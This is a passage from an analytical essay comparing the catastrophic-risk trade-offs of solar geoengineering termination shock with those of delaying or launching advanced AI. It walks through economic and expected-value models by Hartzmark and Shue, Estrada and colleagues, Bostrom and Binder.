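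Ending solar geoengineering without rapid warming takes far longer than a decade. Parker and Irvine calculate that to keep the extra warming below 0.2°C per decade, operators would need 50 years for each degree of cooling withdrawn. In the worked example, that means 40 years at 560 ppm and 75 years at 700 ppm, unless someone removes carbon dioxide from the air in the meantime.

A programme might also stop only in part. *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer emulator that can represent several countries spraying at different latitudes without coordination, each of which may stop independently. If one country stopped, the planet would lose only that country's share of the cooling, but the pattern of temperature and rainfall could shift because the particles would be spread differently. The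 emulator runs on a laptop, so researchers can try many more such cases than they could with full climate models. It does not simulate the seasons or changes in natural variability, and its developers warn against using it directly for detailed studies of impacts.

### How fast species would have to move

*Speed of environmental change frames relative ecological risk* explains that ecologists measure the speed of warming as climate velocity, which is how fast and in what direction an organism would have to travel to stay at the same temperature. Climate velocity can be high on a flat plain even when the warming is modest, because the nearest cooler place is far away. It can be lower on a mountainside, where a short climb may be enough.

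Christopher Trisos and colleagues (2018) calculated climate velocities for a termination. As one co-author recounts in *Geoengineering could have animals running for their lives*, they used existing GeoMIP simulations in which a programme adds 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere each year under moderate greenhouse gas emissions. That is about a quarter of what Mount Pinatubo released in 1991. The programme runs for 50 years and then stops abruptly.

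If solar geoengineering stopped, species would have to move more than 10 kilometres a year to keep up with the changing climate, according to Physics World. Species responding to present warming have shifted by an average of 1.7 kilometres a year. The University of Maryland's *unsustained geoengineering could have animals running their lives* reports that the required speed could exceed 50 kilometres a year in tropical seas. Even a species that moved fast enough might still lose the temperature or rainfall it needs, because in some temperate grasslands and forests the areas with the right temperature and those with the right rainfall would move in directions more than 90 degrees apart.

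The danger is concentrated in the tropics, which fits the results of Jones and colleagues. In their models, the Arctic warms most after geoengineering stops, but warming tends to speed up most, relative to ordinary climate change, at low latitudes and over the oceans.

Climate velocity measures species' exposure to warming, but it does not show how many would go extinct, because some can tolerate a new temperature where they are or find shade or deeper water nearby. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* estimates that the planet is already warming by about 1°C in 50 years and concludes that this is too fast for most land species to adapt to. A termination like the one in the GeoMIP experiment would bring that much warming in about ten years. It seems safe to infer that more species would be lost as a result.

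### The 2020 cut in ship pollution

A small loss of masking has already happened. In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, lowered the limit on sulphur in ship fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% to protect health. Sulphur pollution from ships forms particles that reflect sunlight and brighten low clouds, so the cleaner fuel also removed some cooling. The particles last only days in the lower atmosphere, so their cooling effect on the energy balance disappeared almost as soon as ships changed fuel.

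Estimates of how much the 2020 cut in sulphur from ship fuel warms the planet differ by several times. Tianle Yuan and colleagues (2024), who called the cut an "inadvertent geoengineering termination shock", put the extra heating at 0.2 watts per square metre averaged over the ocean, or roughly 0.14 over the whole planet. They thought it could double the rate of warming in the 2020s. George Jordan and Matthew Henry (2024) found almost the same global heating in another climate model, but it raised the average temperature of the 2020s by only about 0.05°C. The two estimates differ mainly in how much warming that heating can produce within a few years.

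James Hansen and colleagues (2025) estimated that the heating was much higher, at about 0.5 watts per square metre. They inferred this from satellite measurements showing that the planet, and busy shipping regions in particular, had begun to absorb more sunlight. But clouds also change naturally and in response to warming, and China has been cutting its sulphur pollution, so the increase may have several causes. Duncan Watson-Parris and colleagues (2025) concluded that the shipping rule's effect on surface temperature is still within the range of natural variability.

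The lower estimates seem more likely for the first few years, because several modelling groups reached them independently and Hansen's method has trouble isolating the ships' effect. On those estimates, the lost cooling is far below the 0.4°C at which Parker and Irvine think a stop starts to be dangerous. The ship rule is good evidence that removing reflective pollution warms the planet, but it is little guide to what a large termination would do. Anyone running a small geoengineering programme might find the warming masked by its particles just as hard to measure as the effect of the ship rule.

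### From rapid warming to catastrophe

A termination shock would not make the planet hotter than it would have been without geoengineering if emissions were the same. In most of the GeoMIP runs, the planet was still slightly cooler 20 years after the stop than in the runs without dimming, because the ocean had absorbed less heat. Any catastrophe caused by termination but not by ordinary warming would therefore have to come from the speed of the change, or from extra emissions that people allowed because the particles were hiding the warming.

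The speed of warming probably matters, because farmers can change crops and cities can build defences more easily over several decades than over one, and a worldwide rebound would strain many countries at once. But SRM360 lists the effect of short-term warming rates on societies and ecosystems as an open question. The termination experiments described above simulate temperature, rain, ice and vegetation, but not food markets, migration or governments, so any death toll estimated from them depends on further assumptions.

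Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, go furthest in linking the particles to global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10–25% of the world's population and serious disruption of at least one critical global system. They judge that none of the particles' known direct environmental effects would come close to that scale. They worry most about termination after the particles have masked much warming, especially if another disaster caused the stop and left people less able to cope.

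The argument is reasonable and describes a mechanism that people can examine, but it comes from a literature review and a diagram of how the dangers could affect one another, not from a simulation of harvests or deaths. Tang and Kemp looked for plausible outcomes without assigning probabilities, and they describe the risk of failures spreading from one system to another as highly understudied.

In their economic model, Hartzmark and Shue assume that a termination permanently destroys part of the economy's productivity, and that this loss grows faster than the amount of warming that geoengineering had masked. In their main case, which has a 2°C target, stopping at 800 ppm unmasks 1.5°C of warming and destroys 12.5% of productivity, on top of the ordinary damage from a hotter climate. They regard this as pessimistic. The loss would be very large, but the model doesn't include deaths, so we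 can't tell whether it would meet Tang and Kemp's definition of a catastrophe.

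## Whether solar geoengineering lowers or raises total catastrophic risk

Solar geoengineering would reduce the danger from heat but add the danger of rapid warming if it were terminated. Whether it lowers or raises total risk depends partly on how likely a programme is to stop permanently. Climate simulations can't estimate that likelihood, because modellers stop the cooling by assumption.

### Could anyone restart it in time?

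Parker and Irvine think solar geoengineering is unlikely to stop for long once it has begun. Temperatures would hardly rise in the first few months of an interruption, so anyone with spare aircraft could take over before it did much harm. Terrorists would have to disable most of the hundreds of aircraft, which would fly from many airfields, although a cyberattack might conceivably ground them all at once.

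Restarting would also be affordable after almost any disaster. New equipment would cost about $50 billion at the high end of estimates. The world's output would have to fall by more than 90% before that exceeded 1% of the combined income of the 20 largest economies. The United States or China could lose 70% of its economy and still pay for the whole restart with less than 1% of what remained. By comparison, the First World War and the 1918 flu together cut Europe's output by 13%, and the Second World War cut it by 21%.

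A government could also choose to stop spraying particles, but this wouldn't end the cooling if other countries could continue it. To end it abruptly, the government would have to prefer a termination shock to a slow phase-out and force that choice on everyone else. Parker and Irvine compare this with nuclear power, where people who opposed a reactor near their homes want it closed safely and would not welcome a meltdown. They admit a troubling consequence, which is that people harmed by the particles might be unable to stop the spraying.

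Counter-geoengineering could undermine this argument. *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) discusses two forms, which would either warm the planet to offset the cooling or neutralise the particles. A single state might use it to undo cooling that all the others wanted to keep. The threat of this might deter a country from deploying solar geoengineering alone, but it might also make relations between states less stable.

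The political theorist McKinnon objects in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique* that these safeguards need governments and companies to trust one another for decades, perhaps centuries. Suppose China makes the drones that carry the particles, Russia the nozzles, Iran the sulphur compounds and Canada the monitoring systems. Spreading the programme over four countries would not protect it, because an earthquake in China or an attack in Canada could still stop it. Duplicating every part would at least double the cost, and the countries holding the duplicates would have to coordinate with the makers of the originals.

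McKinnon worries even more about complete backup systems held by single states. A state that restarted the cooling would control the world's temperature, so any state with a backup would have a motive to sabotage the existing programme and replace it. Rival states would see this and build backups too, and the resulting arms race would make termination more likely.

The example of the four countries works only if each makes a different part, whereas Parker and Irvine want several countries that can each run a programme. Sabotage is possible, but a saboteur gains little if others can restart just as fast, and risks a shock that would hurt everyone. McKinnon has a stronger case in doubting that governments will do something just because they can afford it, since they could also have afforded to cut emissions. But emissions cuts need many countries to pay for a benefit they share, while one country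 could restart particle injections cheaply and gain from it at once.

McKinnon argues that decision-makers should not assume cooperation will succeed when the possible losses are massive, people understand the mechanism that would cause them, and the conditions for that mechanism are building up. Such a danger calls for precaution even if nobody knows that cooperation will fail or can give the danger's exact probability. But severe warming meets the same conditions. The test gives a good reason to cut emissions, and it doesn't settle which danger to accept if the cuts fall short.

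### Latent risk and the double catastrophe

Both sides agree that a global catastrophe could stop a geoengineering programme and prevent it from restarting. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp call this a latent risk, meaning one that is dormant in ordinary times but becomes active under other conditions. They argue that the particles would make the likely outcomes of climate change milder and the unlikely ones much worse.

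*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how this could happen. In its scenario, emissions stay high while the particles hold the temperature steady. Then a pandemic kills much of the world's population and ends trade between regions. The survivors live in isolated farming communities, where harvests shrink as fuel and fertiliser run out. People have farmed by hand for most of history, so these communities could probably manage in a stable climate.

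As the sunlight-reflecting particles fall out of the air, temperatures start to climb by several degrees a decade. Farmers no longer know which crops will suit the coming year, and the climate scientists who might have told them are gone. Even farmers who guess correctly might not have the seed. Baum and colleagues think the survivors might adapt and rebuild, but they can't rule out human extinction.

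If a nuclear war interrupted solar geoengineering, soot from burning cities would first cool the planet while the geoengineering particles thinned out. Survivors would face this cold period, then rapid warming once the soot cleared.

Temperatures could rise by several degrees in a decade only if geoengineering had been masking a very large amount of warming. If it had been masking about a degree, the survivors would face closer to 1°C of warming in the first decade. That would still be bad for people without trade or fertiliser, but it is much harder to see how it would cause human extinction.

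The risk also depends on who runs the programme. One run by a wealthy individual or a single small country might stop easily, because its backer could lose money, power or interest. But it would probably be small, and the rest of the world would be intact and able to take over. A broad coalition's programme would be much harder to stop. Baum and colleagues think that not even the Second World War would have been enough to stop one, since it left industry intact in the United States and other countries. Because it is so durable, a coalition's programme could grow for decades, and it would fail only when the world was least able to cope.

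Tang and Kemp consider two disasters on that scale. One is an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and they cite a model that puts the chance of this at 0.9% a year. The other is a solar storm like the one of 1859, which could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics worldwide for months or years, with less than a day's warning. Estimates of its probability over the next decade or so run from 0.46% to 20.3%. The damage could outlast the grace period for restarting particle injections, and governments would have other emergencies to deal with.

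Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would act sensibly afterwards. By one estimate, three billion extra doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have been worth about $17.4 trillion. They would have cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. Tang and Kemp still conclude that only a global calamity, combined with heavy masking of warming, would cause a catastrophe of this kind, and they leave open whether the particles would be worse than warming.

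For that choice, Baum and colleagues propose deploying geoengineering if climate change alone is more likely to cause a global catastrophe than the double catastrophe is. They base this rule on expected value. If the permanent loss of civilisation outweighs everything else, the better option is the one that makes it less likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance this century of a disaster big enough to end the geoengineering programme, and that the resulting rebound in warming adds five percentage points to the chance that civilisation never recovers. Deployment then adds 0.5 percentage points (10% of 5) to the risk of permanent collapse. It lowers the total risk only if the particles remove more than 0.5 points of the risk that warming itself destroys civilisation. Nobody has good estimates for any of these quantities. The calculation also leaves out the possibility,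 which Baum and colleagues concede, that a society spared decades of warming might be stronger when the disaster came.

### What half a percent a year adds up to

Hartzmark and Shue assume that a running programme has a 0.5% chance each year of stopping for good. If the yearly chance is p and stays the same, the chance of at least one such stop in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 0.5% over a century, this gives 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

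| Yearly chance of a permanent stop | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% |
| 4% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A programme with a 0.5% chance of failing each year would last 200 years on average, but it would more likely than not fail before then. The risk accumulates only while the programme runs, so one that ends safely after 50 years has no further chance to fail.

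Hartzmark and Shue list 0.5% among their pessimistic assumptions because governments would try hard to keep a large programme going and to restart it if it stopped. The figure doesn't look especially pessimistic compared with the estimates for nuclear war and solar storms, although many such disasters would not end a programme permanently. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

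### A model in which geoengineering helps

In Hartzmark and Shue's economic model, a country that suffers badly from heat forces deployment once warming reaches 2°C, at about 512 ppm of carbon dioxide. The particles then hold the temperature there. If the programme stops, nobody ever restarts it. The permanent loss of productivity depends on the masked warming E:

Loss = 1 − exp(−0.0498 × E^2.5)

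The model's other version replaces the exponent of 2.5 with 1.5 but keeps the same loss at 800 ppm, so that stopping a younger programme hurts more. The formula gives roughly these losses:

| CO2 (ppm) | Masked warming | Loss, main version | Loss, exponent of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.3°C | 0.2% | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5°C | 1% | 3% |
| 700 | 1.0°C | 5% | 8% |
| 800 | 1.5°C | 12.5% | 12.5% |

People in the model are still better off on average with geoengineering than without it. The gain is worth 0.015% of consumption when valued today and 0.193% when valued at deployment. The particles prevent decades of damage before much masked warming builds up, and cheap clean energy or cheap carbon removal often arrives in time to limit the buildup. Today's gain is so small partly because one of these breakthroughs often comes before anyone needs to deploy.

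Geoengineering still raises welfare if the loss at 800 ppm doubles to 25%, or if the yearly chance of failure rises with the amount of cooling. It lowers welfare if the average programme lasts 25 years, meaning a 4% chance of failure each year, and the exponent is 1.5. With both changes, welfare falls by 0.006% of consumption as seen from today and by 0.073% at deployment. Under the main assumptions, above 831 ppm of carbon dioxide, a world with a programme running is also worse off than one with the same carbon dioxide and no programme, because so much warming would return if the programme failed.

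These numbers are small, and harms that the model leaves out could change their sign. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that a programme harmful enough for governments to shut it down would probably also do harm while it ran, and that they don't count this harm. They also don't treat termination as more harmful when it follows a war or a pandemic. Their result is about average prosperity, so it doesn't show whether the particles make the collapse of civilisation more or less likely.

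### A model in which it usually doesn't

Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, reach a much less favourable result, mainly because they make catastrophe depend on the speed of warming. They treat 0.015°C a year as safe. If r is the fastest warming so far, as a multiple of that safe rate, the chance of catastrophe is:

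1 / (1 + e^(−2 × (r − 8)))

The chance of catastrophe is 50% when warming reaches eight times the safe rate, or 1.2°C a decade, and almost 100% at eleven times. The catastrophe costs 25% of world output at 3°C of warming, and the cost grows with the fourth power of the temperature, so it would be about 5% at 2°C and 79% at 4°C. Once rapid warming has raised the chance of catastrophe, the chance stays raised for the rest of the century.

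In the first scenario, the particles replace emissions cuts altogether and mask about 2.1°C of warming by 2100. If failure means an abrupt stop, the programme does more good than harm only if its yearly chance of failure is below roughly 0.5%. If operators can spread the returning warming over 20 years, that limit rises to 4.5%. The worst outcome comes at a failure rate of about 3% rather than at the highest rate tested, because a very unreliable programme tends to fail early, when it is masking little warming.

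The outcome is much better when governments also cut emissions. If steep cuts begin in 2030, geoengineering reduces expected damage in most cases, except where the masked warming returns in less than five years. If the cuts begin in 2040, it reduces expected damage only if the warming takes at least eight to ten years to return, and if they begin in 2050, usually more than 13. An uncontrolled stop brings most of the warming back in five to eight years, so delaying emissions cuts can make a stop disastrous when it would otherwise have been survivable.

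Estrada and colleagues say that their numbers are illustrative. Their main settings nearly rule out a catastrophe from ordinary warming, even at the very high emissions they assume, while a termination can easily cause one. Without particles, warming reaches about four times the safe rate, but the formula gives only a 0.03% chance of catastrophe. When they lower the rate of warming that triggers catastrophe, the world without particles becomes dangerous too. Geoengineering then looks better if it ends gradually, but still usually looks worse if it ends abruptly.

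The two models therefore differ mostly over things that nobody has measured. Hartzmark and Shue assume that the harm from termination depends on how much warming was masked, and that carbon prices and inventions hold emissions down. Estrada and colleagues assume that the harm depends on how fast temperatures then rise, and they include very high emissions in their worst case. Both find that geoengineering becomes dangerous when it masks a large amount of warming. Given this finding and latent risk, a small programme alongside deep emissions cuts would probably lower total risk, while a large one in place of cuts would probably raise the risk of the worst outcomes.

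Estrada and colleagues argue that governments will be tempted by geoengineering because they have failed to cooperate on emissions, and that the same failure would make them bad at running it. This is a serious warning. They also argue that a world able to manage the particles safely would probably have solved the emissions problem and would not need them. This goes too far, because even a world that cuts emissions quickly may still face warming from earlier emissions, and running a fleet of aircraft is a smaller political task than rebuilding every country's energy supply.

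### A ban has a tail too

If warming is close to what most people expect and emissions fall, a ban on solar geoengineering does little harm. It does the most harm when several things go wrong at once, such as the climate being more sensitive than expected and clean technology arriving late. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, the value of having geoengineering available rises from 0.015% to 0.22% of consumption if neither of the model's two breakthroughs ever comes, and from 0.19% to 0.56% once warming has reached 2°C.

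A ban would also remove a way to cool the planet quickly. Baum and colleagues imagine scientists discovering that a major ice sheet is about to collapse. Emissions cuts would act too slowly to save it, but reflective particles might cool the planet in time. They cite an estimate that a programme would take about ten years to develop and deploy. If the ban stopped research as well as deployment, governments could start that work only after they saw the danger, which might be too late for the particles to help.

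The other danger of a ban is that somebody deploys anyway. Hartzmark and Shue cite costs of a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10 billion to $20 billion at full scale, which many countries could afford. Parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf have already come close to a combination of heat and humidity that even healthy people in the shade can't survive for long. A government that expects millions of its citizens to die may not care about sanctions. If more careful countries had obeyed the ban, its programme might begin with poor monitoring, no backup and hostile neighbours.

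That argument is about enforcement, and supporters of a non-use agreement can answer that a ban would still make deployment rarer. Their case is strongest against using geoengineering to mask a large amount of warming. A credible ban would remove the risk of termination and an excuse for delaying emissions cuts. Hartzmark and Shue calculate that the prospect of geoengineering lowers today's optimal carbon tax by about 3.4% and raises the value of fossil fuel companies by 6.5%. Estrada and colleagues find only a narrow range of safe cases, which they think supports the concerns behind non-use, but they also see a need for research.

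The case for a ban is weakest for research. Hartzmark and Shue point out that even someone sure that deployment would be catastrophic has a reason to support studying it, because a country facing deadly heat will give up on deployment only if it learns that deployment would hurt it more than the warming. But a research programme could create experts and companies that want the technology used, so this argument supports public research more than commercial development.

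### The European Union and other governments

The European Union's treaties base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle but don't define it, so both sides of the debate over solar geoengineering can cite it. Supporters of non-use can read the EU's call for "full application" of the principle as a reason to stop development until someone shows that the technology is safe. Supporters of research can point to the European Commission's 2000 guidance, under which officials should examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. On that reading, officials would have to examine a ban in the same way as a deployment. Estrada and colleagues place a 2024 EU publication in a middle group that favours a moratorium on use, along with responsible research and international talks.

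Elsewhere, official opinion leans towards restriction. Hartzmark and Shue list three examples. In 2023, an advisory committee of the UN Human Rights Council recommended that states prohibit developing geoengineering and restrict outdoor experiments. Mexico announced the same year that it would prohibit experiments. In 2025, the German Environment Agency recommended an international non-use agreement and, in principle, a ban on field experiments. The UN Environment Programme's position of May 2026 is milder because it allows for research.

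Apart from Mexico's announcement, these are recommendations and don't bind a country that decides it can't wait. They also deal more with who should hold back than with what the rest of the world would do if someone went ahead.

### Designs that shrink the tail

The surest way to limit a termination shock is to mask less warming. Estrada and colleagues compared programmes of different sizes across combinations of failure rates from 0% to 10% a year and phase-outs of one to 20 years. With steep emissions cuts from 2030, a programme that cools the planet by 0.3°C adds to expected damage in 9.7% of the combinations, and one that cools it by 2°C does so in 59.4%. Without emissions cuts, the shares are 25.7% and 95.9%. These are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a programme would add to damage.

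A small programme protects less against severe warming. This is why Hartzmark and Shue get their largest gain from deploying at once and preventing all further warming, in a model where stopping a young programme causes only a small loss. A small programme may also be hard to keep small. Hartzmark and Shue argue that a country which needs more cooling would add its own particles, and Tang and Kemp expect fossil fuel companies to push for a thicker layer so that they can keep selling. A limit on how much warming the programme masks is of little use unless emissions are falling fast enough for people to keep to it.

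Phasing the particles out slowly prevents the shock but keeps the world exposed to a sudden failure for longer. At the safe pace of 50 years for each degree, a programme that masks 1°C has a 22% chance of failing during the phase-out if the yearly chance of failure is 0.5%. The danger shrinks as the masking does, so a failure near the end would do little harm. Starting the phase-out from a lower peak leaves less warming to release and less time for the programme to fail.

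Backup capacity deals with local failures such as an attack, a coup or an earthquake. To meet McKinnon's objection, several countries would each need a complete system, and they would need to agree in advance on who takes over and have inspectors they all trust. To survive a solar storm or a nuclear war, the aircraft and their ground equipment would also need protection from electrical damage. Tang and Kemp say the technology to make such a system resilient to extreme solar storms doesn't exist yet. They recommend relying on a mix of methods because some, such as storing carbon in forests, keep working when the power grid fails.

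Baum and colleagues also propose building communities that could feed themselves during a global catastrophe. These communities would help after a pandemic or a nuclear war whether or not anyone had used particles to cool the planet, so building them is a risk-superior move.

Of these measures, only carbon removal gets rid of the masked warming itself, but it is slow. Hartzmark and Shue assume that a breakthrough would let the world remove 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.92 ppm. At that rate, with no new emissions and ignoring what oceans and forests absorb, returning to the 512 ppm at which their programme begins would take 25 years from 560 ppm and 98 years from 700 ppm.

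Cheap removal can also undermine itself, because in the model it lowers the price of carbon and so encourages people to burn more fossil fuel. Without cheap clean energy, the carbon dioxide concentration then stays near 644 ppm. The chance of safely stopping particle injection before a termination is about 62% for a programme that has just begun, with neither breakthrough. At 650 ppm it is 47%, and having both breakthroughs raises it only to 64%. Keeping carbon dioxide low therefore improves the chance of a safe ending about as much as inventing both technologies later.

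## What protection is lost when advanced AI is delayed

Delaying advanced AI may give up much more than the cooling lost by banning solar geoengineering, because disease, ageing, pandemics and war continue during the delay. A superintelligence might reduce all of them if it were aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people intend. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, and thinks it could also help governments avoid wars and defend against new bioweapons.

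Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient at once. Without it, the risk of death on any one day is small, but it accumulates over time. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is likely to become available in time. Similarly, a pause makes sense if AI becomes safer faster than the other dangers accumulate.

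### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a model that has only two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. Suppose that after a successful launch everyone's yearly risk of death fell to about 0.07%, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

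(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the calculation assumes that people who survive the launch live another 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to 33%. If life after the launch were twice as good as life today, the threshold would be 98.6% with 1,400 years of life and 66.7% with the 20-year extension.

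Even a 33% risk to everyone's life is enormous. It is acceptable under the model because the only loss included is the 40 years that each living person would otherwise have had.

### When waiting stops paying

People can also launch later, when safety research has made AI less dangerous. Suppose the chance that a launch kills everyone is p0 today and falls at a rate of k a year, so that after t years it is:

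P = p0 × e^(−kt)

If the yearly death rate is 1/40 (2.5%) before advanced AI is launched and 1/1,400 (about 0.07%) afterwards, anyone who lives to see a successful launch can expect to live another 1,400 years on average.

Each year of waiting has two benefits. People live one more ordinary year, and the launch becomes safer, which is worth kP/m1 years of life. The cost is that a fraction m0 of people die before the launch and miss the (1 − P)/m1 years they could have expected from it. Waiting stops paying when the benefits equal the cost:

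1 + kP/m1 = m0(1 − P)/m1

Multiplying both sides by m1 and solving for P gives the launch risk at which people should stop waiting:

P = (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

With k = 0.1, the stopping point is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes nearly nine and a half years to fall that far. Bostrom gets 9.4 years because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10% each year, which is slightly faster. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the stopping point drops to about 7% and the wait grows to 20 years.

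These numbers illustrate the rule and are not predictions, since nobody knows the starting risk or how quickly research reduces it. Bostrom's tables show how much the best wait changes with the assumptions. The table below assumes a starting risk of 50% and shows how the best wait depends on the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

| Assumptions | None | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
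|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Launch now | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of delay | Never launch | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| The same, with some aversion to risk | Launch now | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

In the basic model, slow safety research is a reason to launch at once, because most people alive today would die before the risk fell very far. But someone who gives less weight to distant years would wait for decades, even if the research were just as slow.

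A more elaborate version of the model lets the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom expects it to be fastest after developers build a system that can do everything they want but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the real system and use it to help with the research. The best plan in this version is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

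*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* casts some doubt on this. It models the 18 months after AI can fully automate software engineering, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down. A one-year pause for safety research at the beginning cuts that risk to 15%, and starting the pause later doesn't lower it further. Starting in the tenth month is best only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned on weaker models becomes useless. Even then, the later start leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

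This model also counts the state risk from AI systems already in use, which Bostrom's basic model leaves out. From about the sixteenth month, an extra month of waiting at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good.

### Counting only extinction

The calculation changes if the aim is to keep humanity in existence. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites as an earlier treatment of the problem, people weigh the state risk of waiting against the transition risk of launching. Let b be the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence causes human extinction, and suppose a successful launch removes all such dangers. If people launch after t years, humanity's chance of survival is:

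e^(−bt) × (1 − P)

Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by kP but adds a background risk of b, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. The two balance when kP = b(1 − P), so the stopping point is:

P = b / (k + b)

With k = 0.1 and a background risk of 0.01% a year, people should wait until the launch risk is about 0.1%. If the launch risk starts at 50%, this takes 62 years. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, they should wait only until the launch risk is about 1%, which takes 39 years. These figures are also illustrations.

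This is almost the same formula as before, with b in place of the death rate m0. The recommended wait is longer because humanity is much less likely to die out in a given year than a person is to die. The table uses the same assumptions as the examples above, with a background risk of 0.01% a year.

| Launch | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
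|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 700 years | 50% |
| After 9.5 years | 19% | 899 years | 81% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 548 years | 98.6% |
| After 62 years | 0.1% | 328 years | 99.3% |

Waiting 39 years instead of nine and a half to launch advanced AI lowers the life expectancy of people alive today by about 350 years, because most of them would die before the launch. It also makes humanity about 18 percentage points more likely to survive, and facts about AI cannot settle which of these effects matters more.

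The two aims differ most when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately under the basic life-expectancy model, but to wait about 390 years under the extinction model with a background risk of 0.01% a year.

Binder also pointed out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its country's destruction, perhaps in a nuclear war, would use that as b and launch advanced AI once the risk from doing so fell to 9%, after only 17 years. A safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore make extinction more likely, if it led such a government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

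### Why Bostrom's earlier argument favoured delay

In 2003, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay in technological progress is worthwhile if it makes humanity a little more likely to survive. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people could live in them for much of that time. A delay of 10 million years would lose at most about 1% of that future, so lowering the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding the delay.

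The 2003 and 2026 arguments reach different conclusions because the first counts everyone who might ever live and the second counts only people alive now. Bostrom had already noted in 2003 that those who care only about people alive now have more reason to hurry. The 2026 paper leaves the question of future generations for later work.

The 10-million-year figure assumes that waiting is safe, so it is also not a recommendation to wait that long. If there is a 0.01% chance of extinction each year, a century of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the one-point reduction the delay was meant to achieve. At 0.1% a year, this takes a decade. Someone who cares about the distant future can therefore still object to a long pause, but they need to show that the background risk is large.

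### How large the background risk is

McAleese takes estimates of existential risk, which covers the permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of such a catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. State risks like these total about 0.003% a year. If they were the only reason to hurry, the optimal delay in the extinction model above would be about 74 years.

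Ord's larger estimates are for technologies that people are still developing. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and roughly 5% from other technological dangers, including unforeseen ones. The total is about 8%, not far below his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% is about 0.08% a year, and the recommended wait falls to about 41 years.

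McAleese guesses that a year of safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point. On these figures, a year of delay removes about 12 times as much risk as it adds. The guess is very uncertain, and the advantage of delay would shrink as the easiest safety problems were solved.

The even spread is a simplification, because most of the 8% comes from particular technologies. A short AI pause might therefore sacrifice almost no protection, or it might leave humanity without help when one of those technologies arrives. For example, an aligned superintelligence that came first could guide people through the arrival of engineered diseases. But developing superintelligence first could mean developing it before anyone knew how to align it. McAleese's alternative is to slow down all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, which would need extensive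 international cooperation.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping technological progress leaves people exposed indefinitely to any dangerous technology that already exists. Further progress can bring technical solutions, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

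This is a good argument against freezing technology as a whole, but a weaker one for speeding up its most dangerous part. The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* assumes that progress speeds up equally in every field. It also allows that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if going faster is itself dangerous. People who support an AI pause think both conditions are likely in a race to build superintelligence.

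### Killing 97% of people

The life-expectancy model scores a launch by the average number of years people can expect to live. Bostrom notes that x, the chance that everyone dies, could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone therefore scores the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people, if survivors would live 1,400 years in either case.

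Hardly anyone would accept the second launch, but the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to have children or continue anything that people value. Critics conclude that the first is unacceptable too. The same argument applies at lower risks. Launching at a 19% risk, as the basic model recommends in the example above, causes as many expected deaths as killing about 1.6 billion people.

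One answer is that deliberately killing people is worse than allowing a technology that might kill them. Another is that the second launch is less fair, because a few people gain everything and the rest lose everything. These answers explain why someone might judge the launches differently, but they don't make a 97% risk acceptable. Bostrom doesn't claim they do, and says that the models alone support no particular policy. The objection doesn't refute the more modest point that delay leads to deaths and that anyone who recommends it should count them.

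### Preferences and consent

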